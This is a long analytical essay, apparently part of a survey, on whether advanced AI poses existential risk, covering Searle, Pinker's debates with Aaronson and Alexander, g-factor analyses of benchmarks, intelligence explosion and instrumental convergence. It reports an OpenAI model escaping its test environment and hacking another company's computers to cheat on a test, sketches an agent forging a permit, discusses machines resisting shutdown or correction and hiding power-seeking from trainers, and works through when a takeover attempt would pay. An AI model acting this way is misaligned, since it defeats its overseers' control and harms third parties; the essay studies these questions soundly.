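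Searle came close to granting this himself. He could easily imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill every human in sight. Such robots would have no real motives, but people would still die. If the programmer had meant to write something harmless and produced the same program by mistake, the robots would behave the same way. Only the programmer's good intentions and competence could have protected the victims, and the robots' lack of consciousness could not. So Searle may be right that no computer will ever maliciously set out to kill us, but a computer could still kill us without malice.

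### A missile and a planner

A heat-seeking missile is a clear case of danger without understanding. A sensor in its nose measures the direction of a heat source, and a control circuit moves the fins to keep the missile on course for it. This lets the missile follow an aircraft through a turn, though nothing in it understands what an aircraft is.

The missile is also very limited. A flare can draw it away because its circuit responds only to heat. If the aircraft stays on the ground, the missile cannot switch to another plan, such as bribing a mechanic or sabotaging the fuel supply. People choose when to fire it and at whom, so it fits Searle's picture of a tool that does harm through its users. The missile shows that a machine can kill without understanding anything, but it is no evidence that such a machine could threaten humanity as a whole.

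That would take something like an agent that plans across many domains, such as one whose task is to keep a data centre running. It orders diesel when the power fails and drafts a contract when the supplier asks for one. If a regulator orders the centre to close, it looks for grounds to appeal, and if it finds none, it forges a permit. The agent need not resent the regulator to do this. It has a goal in the sense that matters here if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and changes its behaviour when something gets in the way. An engineer could test for this by observing the agent's behaviour, without knowing whether it feels anything.

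Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could get this far without understanding other agents and their intentions. This is a better objection than Searle's, but "understanding" could mean two things here. If it means a working model of the world, good enough to predict how a regulator will react to a forged permit, then the planner does need it, but nothing in Searle's review shows that a computer cannot have it. If it means conscious understanding, someone has to show that broad competence is impossible without it. Searle would struggle to show this, because his own thought experiment describes a room that answers every question perfectly without understanding any of them.

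In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. According to Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, the proof is a 250,000-page document with 17 million lines of code. People can hardly read it, but the proof-checking program Lean has accepted it. Ball calls the proof a milestone and presents interpreting such results as a human task. If that is right, and it may well be, a machine can do much of the hardest intellectual work while people do the understanding. Anyone who thinks the work must have taken understanding has to admit that a machine now has some.

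The step from mathematics to the planner is still large. A program writing a proof can use a proof checker to test whether each step is valid, and it can retry as many times as needed. A program trying to outwit a government would get few attempts, and the results would arrive late and be hard to interpret. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that very difficult work does not require consciousness, but weaker evidence that no kind of work requires it.

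### What understanding would add

Understanding could change the danger by making a machine more flexible, by giving it real motives, or by giving it concern for others.

Understanding would make a machine more flexible, as a clerk who knows why a form exists can deal with a case the form does not fit. A flexible machine would cause fewer accidents through stupid mistakes. A warning system that mistakes the rising moon for a missile attack, for example, is dangerous because it understands too little. But flexibility also makes a machine with a bad goal more dangerous, because it can carry on when its first plan fails. The argument for existential risk is mostly about machines of this kind.

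Strange mistakes do not reliably show that a machine lacks flexibility. *Superintelligence* contrasts programs that excel at a single game with systems that are good at nearly everything, but actual AI may fit neither description. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious, and that such failures alone do not show a lack of general intelligence.

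Searle thought the whole worry was that a machine might have real motives, such as hatred, envy and ambition. These motives would add to the danger only if they changed what the machine did. Two machines that behave alike in every situation are equally dangerous, even if only one has feelings. Consciousness would matter a great deal, however, to whether a machine could be guilty of anything and whether switching it off would wrong it.

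Of the things understanding might add to a machine, moral concern is the most likely to make it safer. Knowing what hurts people does not guarantee that concern, but sympathy and shame keep most clever people from doing harm. If Searle is right, no program will ever feel sympathy or shame, which removes one possible source of malice but also an ordinary restraint on clever beings. His premise therefore offers little reassurance about a machine that can already plan like the agent in the data centre.

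### Newer versions of the doubt

In his October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball accuses the AI industry of exploiting a long history of stories about "intelligent machines". He thinks politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to criticise what technologists tell them. This is a good reason to distrust words such as "intelligent" and "rogue". But Russell's account of the danger does not depend on them. It requires only a system that selects actions by their expected results and an objective that leaves out something people care about.

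Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, applies the criticism to the OpenAI model that got out of its test environment that summer. Reporters wrote about it as a "silicon serial killer", and Amodei spoke of its agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Ball objects that both descriptions draw attention away from the company. He cites Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that they could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

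Ball is right about who was responsible. But viruses are a problem for the view that danger requires a mind. A virus doesn't understand or want anything, yet if one escapes from a careless laboratory, people still fall ill, even though the laboratory is to blame. Whether engineers could also switch off a more capable system depends on what it can do and how closely they watch it, not on whether it is conscious.

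The philosopher Feser (2026) makes a more traditional objection to defining intelligence in terms of tasks in mathematics, language and science. He says that the capacity for such tasks follows from intelligence but is not its essence, and that something with a different essence can share the same features, as heavy water shares many features with ordinary water. This may be a sound point about definitions, but heavy water can flood a cellar just as ordinary water can. If the danger of AI comes from its features, its essence makes no difference to the danger.

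*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) presents the doubt as comedy. Writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins awards points to Alexander and to Pinker, who wrote *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Alexander fears machines that are significantly smarter than humans. Robbins's Rand asks, "Smarter at what?" and says that the machine perceives nothing, cannot form concepts and "wants nothing".

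The question is fair. To be dangerous, a machine would have to be better at the things that let it get its way against opposition, such as finding flaws in software, making money and persuading people. The rest of the joke is a weaker argument. Rand grants, at least for the moment, that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, but then says that it wants nothing. Both can be true only if wanting is a feeling, and Russell's argument depends only on the goals. Rand also agrees with Pinker that machines depend on chips and electricity that people supply. This is a much better reason for calm, because it would apply equally to a machine with feelings. Alexander replies that people will hand over the power themselves.

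In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes today's AI as "dark inside". At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She objected to the word "superhuman" and the low view of people she thinks it implies, but agreed with Bengio about the dangers of putting powerful and unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence. In an interview with Nautilus, she called language models "mindless toasters that do a lot of cognitive labor without thinking". Bostrom could accept that description, since he worries about the cognitive labour.

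Vallor also told Nautilus that these systems only recirculate the patterns people have put into them, with slight statistical variations, and that their reasoning soon collapses into nonsense when pressed. If she is right, that would be a reason to doubt the danger, because such a machine could hardly invent a plan that nobody had thought of. But her claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, because a model has since helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years.

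Vallor worries most that people will stop trusting their own judgement and leave their decisions to machines. She presents this as an alternative to the usual fears about superintelligence. But if people everywhere did this and could not reverse it, the result would be an existential catastrophe, even if none of the machines understood anything.

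## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

The basic argument starts from the claim that machines may come to exceed human intelligence. This treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine could have more of than a person, and Good's idea of an intelligence explosion adds that this quantity could keep growing. Pinker, a psychologist, rejects this way of talking and has defended his view in two public exchanges, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022 and with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander in autumn 2026.

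### Gadgets and superpowers

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker and a reply by Aaronson. Pinker calls general intelligence a "meaningless" concept because most accounts of it are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or describe a magical power to solve any problem. He proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Since a self-driving car doesn't need to be good at babysitting, he expects engineers to keep building better specialized gadgets, but not an all-purpose superintelligence.

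Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence. As an example, he described a program that would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. With thousands of copies, and similar versions of other geniuses, people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and apply the results. Such a program is possible if a computer can in principle simulate a brain, and whether anybody can build one is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

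Pinker replied that speed helps little with a search through possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten symbols longer, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Aaronson answered that this objection changes his example, because his program already has Einstein's talent for going straight to the promising theories and has the extra speed as well.

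Pinker's point about evidence is harder to answer. Scientists need data from particle accelerators and clinical trials, and thinking faster does not make the data arrive sooner. Suppose that developing a drug takes one year of thinking and four years of trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total only from five years to four. The need for experiments therefore limits how quickly a superintelligence could learn about the world. It could still surpass human scientists, though, because they have to wait for the same trials.

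Aaronson and Pinker continued the debate in July, in Aaronson's post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anybody can describe a being that flies and has X-ray vision, and machines exist that do each of these things, but they use different technologies and share no single substance called "superpower". Aaronson replied that the birth canal and the body's energy supply had limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution had never selected for skill at number theory, so it would be surprising if brains had come anywhere near the physical limit. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who thought it absurd that one device could carry conversations, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s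 but nobody has built, because it would be very difficult to make and of doubtful use.

The computer has turned out to be the better comparison. Developers used much the same kind of training to teach language models to translate, program and do mathematics, rather than building a separate tool for each.

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that formal debates reward clever lines more than truth, and instead set out his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He again objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people and then to machines. He wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know.

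Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below the human level. He also reminds Pinker that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as miscounting the trophies on a table after somebody adds one to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

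Pinker's forecast was wrong, but his main argument did not depend on it. He wrote in the same essay that avoiding such blunders would not in itself bring a model closer to general intelligence. He evidently held to this view in his long reply to Alexander in November, since Robbins credits him for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir.

Pinker's and Alexander's positions are more compatible than either man suggests. Pinker compares general intelligence to the overall score in a pentathlon, which depends on how the organisers weight the five events. But an athlete who beats a rival in all five wins under any weighting. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so Alexander can call it more intelligent without assuming that intelligence is a single substance. Bostrom's superintelligence, which outdoes people in virtually all domains, would be more intelligent than us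 in the same sense. The weighting matters only when each side is better at some things, as is still true of people and today's AI systems.

### How a g factor comes out of test scores

Alexander also draws on intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others. Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since, and they call the statistical factor behind it *g*.

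To extract such a factor, a researcher gives many people the same K tests and rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. The variance of that sum, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The K tests have a total variance of K, so this first component accounts for a share λ/K of the total. Factor analysis is a similar method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test.

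If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, then λ = 1 + (K − 1)r. With four tests and a correlation of 0.5, λ is 2.5 and the first component's share of the variance is 62.5%. With no correlation, λ is 1 and the share is 25%, the same as one test's share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries.

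A large share does not show that people have one general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap in the skills that tests draw on is enough to produce one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then have about 25 skills in common, which produces a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Four such tests would yield the same 62.5% as before, without any general ability. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is very well established, from *g* as a cause inside the head, which remains a theory.

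Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In Aaronson's second post, he says that cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems too. A magazine can combine such features into one rating, but the rating does not explain how an engine works. He adds that if a very high IQ were enough for superintelligence, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

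A *g* score also does not measure an amount. Brock (2026) points out in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that an IQ score places a person relative to the average of a reference group. The scale has no zero, so somebody who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as somebody who scores 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. This is a fair objection to statements about growth rates, such as the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The objection does much less damage to the basic argument, because a ranking without units can still show which of two things is greater, just as the Mohs scale shows that diamond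 will scratch topaz.

Alexander cites studies of other animals in reply to the objection that *g* might be peculiar to humans. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) gathered published reports of tool use, innovation, learning from others and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and found that one factor accounted for most of the differences between species. Krakauer notes that other researchers have found a *g* factor among individual mice. Alexander also cites MacLean and colleagues (2014) as having extended something similar to birds, but this is a poor example because they gave animals of 36 species only two tests, both of self-control, and two tests of one ability cannot reveal a general factor.

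The animal studies support the common view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. But they cover only evolved brains, and they don't show how far the scale extends beyond humans.

### Do AI test scores share one factor?

Researchers have begun to run the same analysis on AI systems, with the models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of problems) as the tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme possibilities. Each benchmark might measure a separate, unrelated ability, or a single ability might account for everything the benchmarks have in common.

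The results are much closer to the second possibility. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put that share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. The formula above predicts that the first component will account for about 81% of the variance, and Zhu found 79.4%.

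These shares are higher than the human ones, but that does not mean AI systems are more generally intelligent than people. The people in a typical study all live at the same time, whereas the models in these studies come from different years. Among mobile phones from the past fifteen years, the ones with better cameras also have better screens and more memory, because newer phones are better at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks.

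Zhu tested how much of the pattern release dates explain, and found that they accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Most of the pattern remained when Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the leading factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also cautions against treating the date trend as noise, since later models really are better.

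Whether one factor is enough depends partly on the method. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors among 29 models, and Zhu mentions another study that found eight among 60. In Zhu's own data, the standard rules for counting factors all gave one. But Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time, concentrating on those meant to imitate paid work, and predicted the hidden scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted them better than one. The gain was about 4% of a benchmark's total variation, and it reversed with prediction methods built on decision trees. A single number seems to miss some structure, but not a great deal.

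It may be growing. Krakauer divided models by period and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that specialised in step-by-step reasoning. The last group contained just four models, so this is no more than a hint, as Krakauer acknowledges. The drop could also have occurred because the leading models all get nearly full marks on older benchmarks. The small differences that remain are then largely chance, so the correlations fall even if the models' abilities still rise together.

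Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" might be a better word than "intelligence" for what such scores measure. A student can do well in every school subject by having a good mind or by having studied everything, and a model trained on much of the internet has done the equivalent of a lot of studying. This distinction matters less for the question of danger than one might expect, because a model can still do harm with skills it learned this way. It matters more when doing harm would require solving problems that its training didn't cover.

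### What a single number hides

The best-known attempt to define machine intelligence as one number is by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. This is a measure of instrumental intelligence, because each environment sets the reward and the agent only has to find a way to earn it.

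Take just three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others, while a generalist is fairly good everywhere:

| | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

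The specialist and the generalist get the same total, although the specialist can do one thing and the generalist can do three. The weights also depend partly on the choice of programming language, because it affects the length of the shortest program. In a language that reversed the order of the weights, the specialist would get 0.125 and the generalist 0.6125. If the most complicated environment were a bank's computer network, an agent that could only break into it would get 0.125 under the original weights, the lowest score of the three agents, even though it might be the most dangerous.

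Legg and Hutter's formula also sets an upper limit on intelligence. They measure program length in a way that keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1, and no score in any environment exceeds 1, so no agent can have an intelligence above 1. This limit is little comfort, since nobody knows how far below it humans are.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks such measures confuse intelligence with skill. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In 2022, Pinker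 similarly compared GPT-3, which had learned from half a trillion words, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, with children, who speak quite well after three years.

By Chollet's measure, a model could be highly skilled but not very intelligent. Such a model could do great damage with its existing skills, but it would be slow to adapt, so people would have a better chance of stopping it by changing the situation.

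In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) start from human psychology and define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Publishing the ten results alongside the total is better than giving a single score, because a total of 90% could mean that a system is nearly as good as an educated adult at everything, or that it is as good at nine abilities but cannot form new long-term memories.

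Other definitions use economic value instead of psychology. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly required AGI to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that economic value depends on demand as well as ability. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Economic value does not work as a definition of intelligence, but it is relevant to risk, because an AI system that does most of the paid work has a great deal of influence whatever its mind is like.

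Uneven profiles can also change quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a single scale and found that this one number predicted their scores well. It also reported another researcher's analysis, which found a smaller second component and nicknamed it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which were typically strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Knowing about a gap in a model's abilities is useful when working with that model, but the gap is a bad basis for predicting what its successors will be unable to do.

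### Improvement without limit

An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Suppose that AI systems carry out all AI research, that their research ability first doubles after 12 months, and that each doubling lets them work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 9 months and the third just under 7. Even an endless series of these shrinking intervals adds up to only 48 months, so in this model research ability becomes infinite within four years, although in reality something would stop it first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the AI systems keep getting better at research.

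The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the slower outcome is more likely. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the old pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess, and that energy and the physics of chips also set limits. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

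He also objects that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. Research then goes only ten times faster, however clever the AI becomes. The slow step might be a training run, building a chip factory or one of Pinker's clinical trials.

The ability to copy AI researchers weakens the objection about ideas. The chip industry took decades to multiply its researchers by 18, but a company with enough computers could do the same with AI researchers by running more copies. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but the basic argument requires only a machine so much more capable than people that it could escape their control, however slowly it arrives. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against the expectation of a sudden leap that leaves no time for correction.

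Some direct evidence now suggests that the feedback Good described has begun. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. But one doubling of the pace is not yet an explosion. The pace would also double if AI instantly did half of the work and people did the rest, and would then stay at that level until AI took over more.

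The mathematical results of 2026 are the clearest evidence against a ceiling at the human level. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, both Millennium Prize problems. In 2022, Aaronson had named original mathematical proofs as one thing to watch for by the end of the decade. Pinker could reply that mathematics is a special case, exempt from his main limit because a proof needs no accelerator or clinical trial. He would be right, so the proofs show little about how fast AI could advance in medicine or in designing its own successors. But they do make it harder to claim that the mechanism itself must reach its limit around the human level.

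Williams, who is sceptical about a sudden explosion, thinks the best arguments on his side concern speed and scale. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement and a more uneven superintelligence than enthusiasts do, but not to expect AI to stop improving. The difference in speed could matter a great deal. If generations of models arrive a year or two apart, people can study the failures of one before they build the next, whereas an explosion might give them a few weeks.

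## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A machine could be better than people at everything and still pose no threat if it had no reason to seek power or no way of getting it. People can have power without seeking it, as an infant king does, or seek it all their lives without getting it. The argument for existential risk therefore needs separate support for the claims that a highly intelligent machine would seek power over people and that it could get it.

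### Why a machine might want power

Pinker thinks the fear that machines will want to dominate us confuses intelligence with motivation. People often want to dominate one another because they descend from the winners of a long competition for food, mates and status. Engineers can build a machine that solves problems but lacks that history, so Pinker sees no reason why it should want to be in charge.

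Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford, expects that even a superintelligent AI would wait for instructions. He argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals except the ones people give them.

Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 offered a reply, instrumental convergence, that does not require a machine to enjoy having power. Bostrom lists means that would help with almost any goal, including survival, resources, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and having better technology. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even without an evolved fear of death.

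Kaplan's main example fits this reply better than it fits his own view. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a test. Kaplan concludes that it had no goals of its own, because it then finished the test and reported its results. He may be right, but the goal OpenAI had given it was enough to make another company's computers useful to it.

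However, Bostrom jumps from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and he would probably fail.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even a machine that pursues power need not pursue much of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for existential catastrophe requires a wide range of intelligent machines to want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and thinks its defenders usually argue for something weaker.

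### A theorem about the off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove part of Bostrom's thesis. A small example illustrates its main idea.

Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second keeps it running and lets it choose among three lasting outcomes, such as a heap of paperclips, a proved theorem and a clean kitchen. Nobody knows what the machine values, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, independently at random from the same range. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest value, so a machine that always chooses the outcome it values most would avoid shutdown 75% of the time. If the second button offered 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99%.

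Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where s is the agent's situation and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V*(s) is the total reward that the best course of action would collect from there, and E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for where it already is, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example lie evenly between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A machine that can still choose among the three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

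The theorem holds even when values are not drawn independently. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of values and count the ways of rearranging it. Suppose a machine values shutdown at 10 and three other outcomes at 7, 4 and 1, so it shuts itself down. There are 24 ways to arrange those values, and only 6 assign the 10 to shutdown. The proof covers environments where one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that includes a copy of what the other choice offers. In these environments, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

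In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of situations within reach. Most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the real score, would therefore favour staying alive.

This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, and Turner and colleagues cite Pinker among those who make it. In their model, the layout of the choices leads the machine to prefer to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct. The machine needs only perfect instrumental intelligence, meaning that it always takes the best action for whatever reward it has.

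The result is also limited to agents that choose perfectly in a finite environment they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. In a footnote to a later version, they add that a reward function does not always describe the goals of the agent trained on it.

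### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad thinks the count of rearrangements is almost irrelevant, because a machine acts on its actual values, not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 would make a crime his favourite option, just as 18 made the machine avoid shutdown. But he helps her because of the values he actually has, and thinking up more crimes would not make him more likely to commit one.

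Turner and colleagues grant part of this. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In his cleverest objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, where the machine can move freely among ten harmless activities, such as ten ways of counting sheep, but can never leave. Ten of the 13 lasting outcomes are now harmless, so the best one is harmless about 77% of the time. If the theorem is a guide to what machines will do, engineers have an easy remedy. If a sophisticated machine would instead regard all ten kinds of sheep-counting as much the same as being off, then the number of outcomes behind a button, which depends on how finely one divides them, was never a good guide to its behaviour. This seems right, and it is a stronger objection than the point about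 old ladies because it applies even if one knows nothing about the machine's goals.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

Gallow shows that the bias towards more choices can favour risking death over staying safe. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Almost all of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so the bias favours pulling it. Killing everybody might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because other people constantly give it decisions to make.

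Gallow's support for the idea that agents would tend to preserve their goals matters more, since a machine that protects its goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes A and B, or change its desires, after which it will certainly choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If the agent values the three outcomes independently and at random, there is a two-in-three chance that the one it values most is one of those two.

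In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may mean the agent isn't irrational after the change, but Häggström's paperclip maximiser decides whether to resist the change while it still has its goal.

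Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of convergence against both critics. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and nobody can rank such choices by power without knowing the agent's goals. The main exception is an agent within reach of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would leave almost every possibility open to it. If Tarsney is right, convergence is of little use for predicting how ordinary machines will behave, but more useful for predicting the behavior of machines that could gain such power, which people have most reason to fear.

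Training could make a system's goals better or worse than goals picked at random. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a rather old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system's answer to a question is a poor test of what it would do with real power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how training might go wrong. Trainers reward useful results, and seeking power often produces them. If trainers punish power-seeking whenever they see it, the system may learn to seek power where they can't see it.

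### When a takeover would be worth the trouble

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, considers how difficult a takeover would be for a machine. She gives herself as an example. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that she does not consider it. A machine would probably find a takeover easier than she would, but the argument for existential risk works only if it is so much easier that it becomes the best plan for almost any goal.

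Whether trying to seize control would help a machine achieve its goal depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose the machine has an 80% chance of achieving its goal by ordinary means. With total control the chance would be 96%, but if it tries to seize control and fails, people will switch it off and it will achieve nothing. If the attempt has probability p of succeeding, it gives the machine a 0.96 × p chance of achieving its goal. The machine should try only if this is more than 0.80, so p must be above about 83%.

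Now suppose the machine wants as many paperclips as possible, and ordinary work would produce 1% as many as total control would. It should then try to take over if its chance of success is better than 1%. The difference comes from the goal, since both machines are equally rational and may be equally intelligent.

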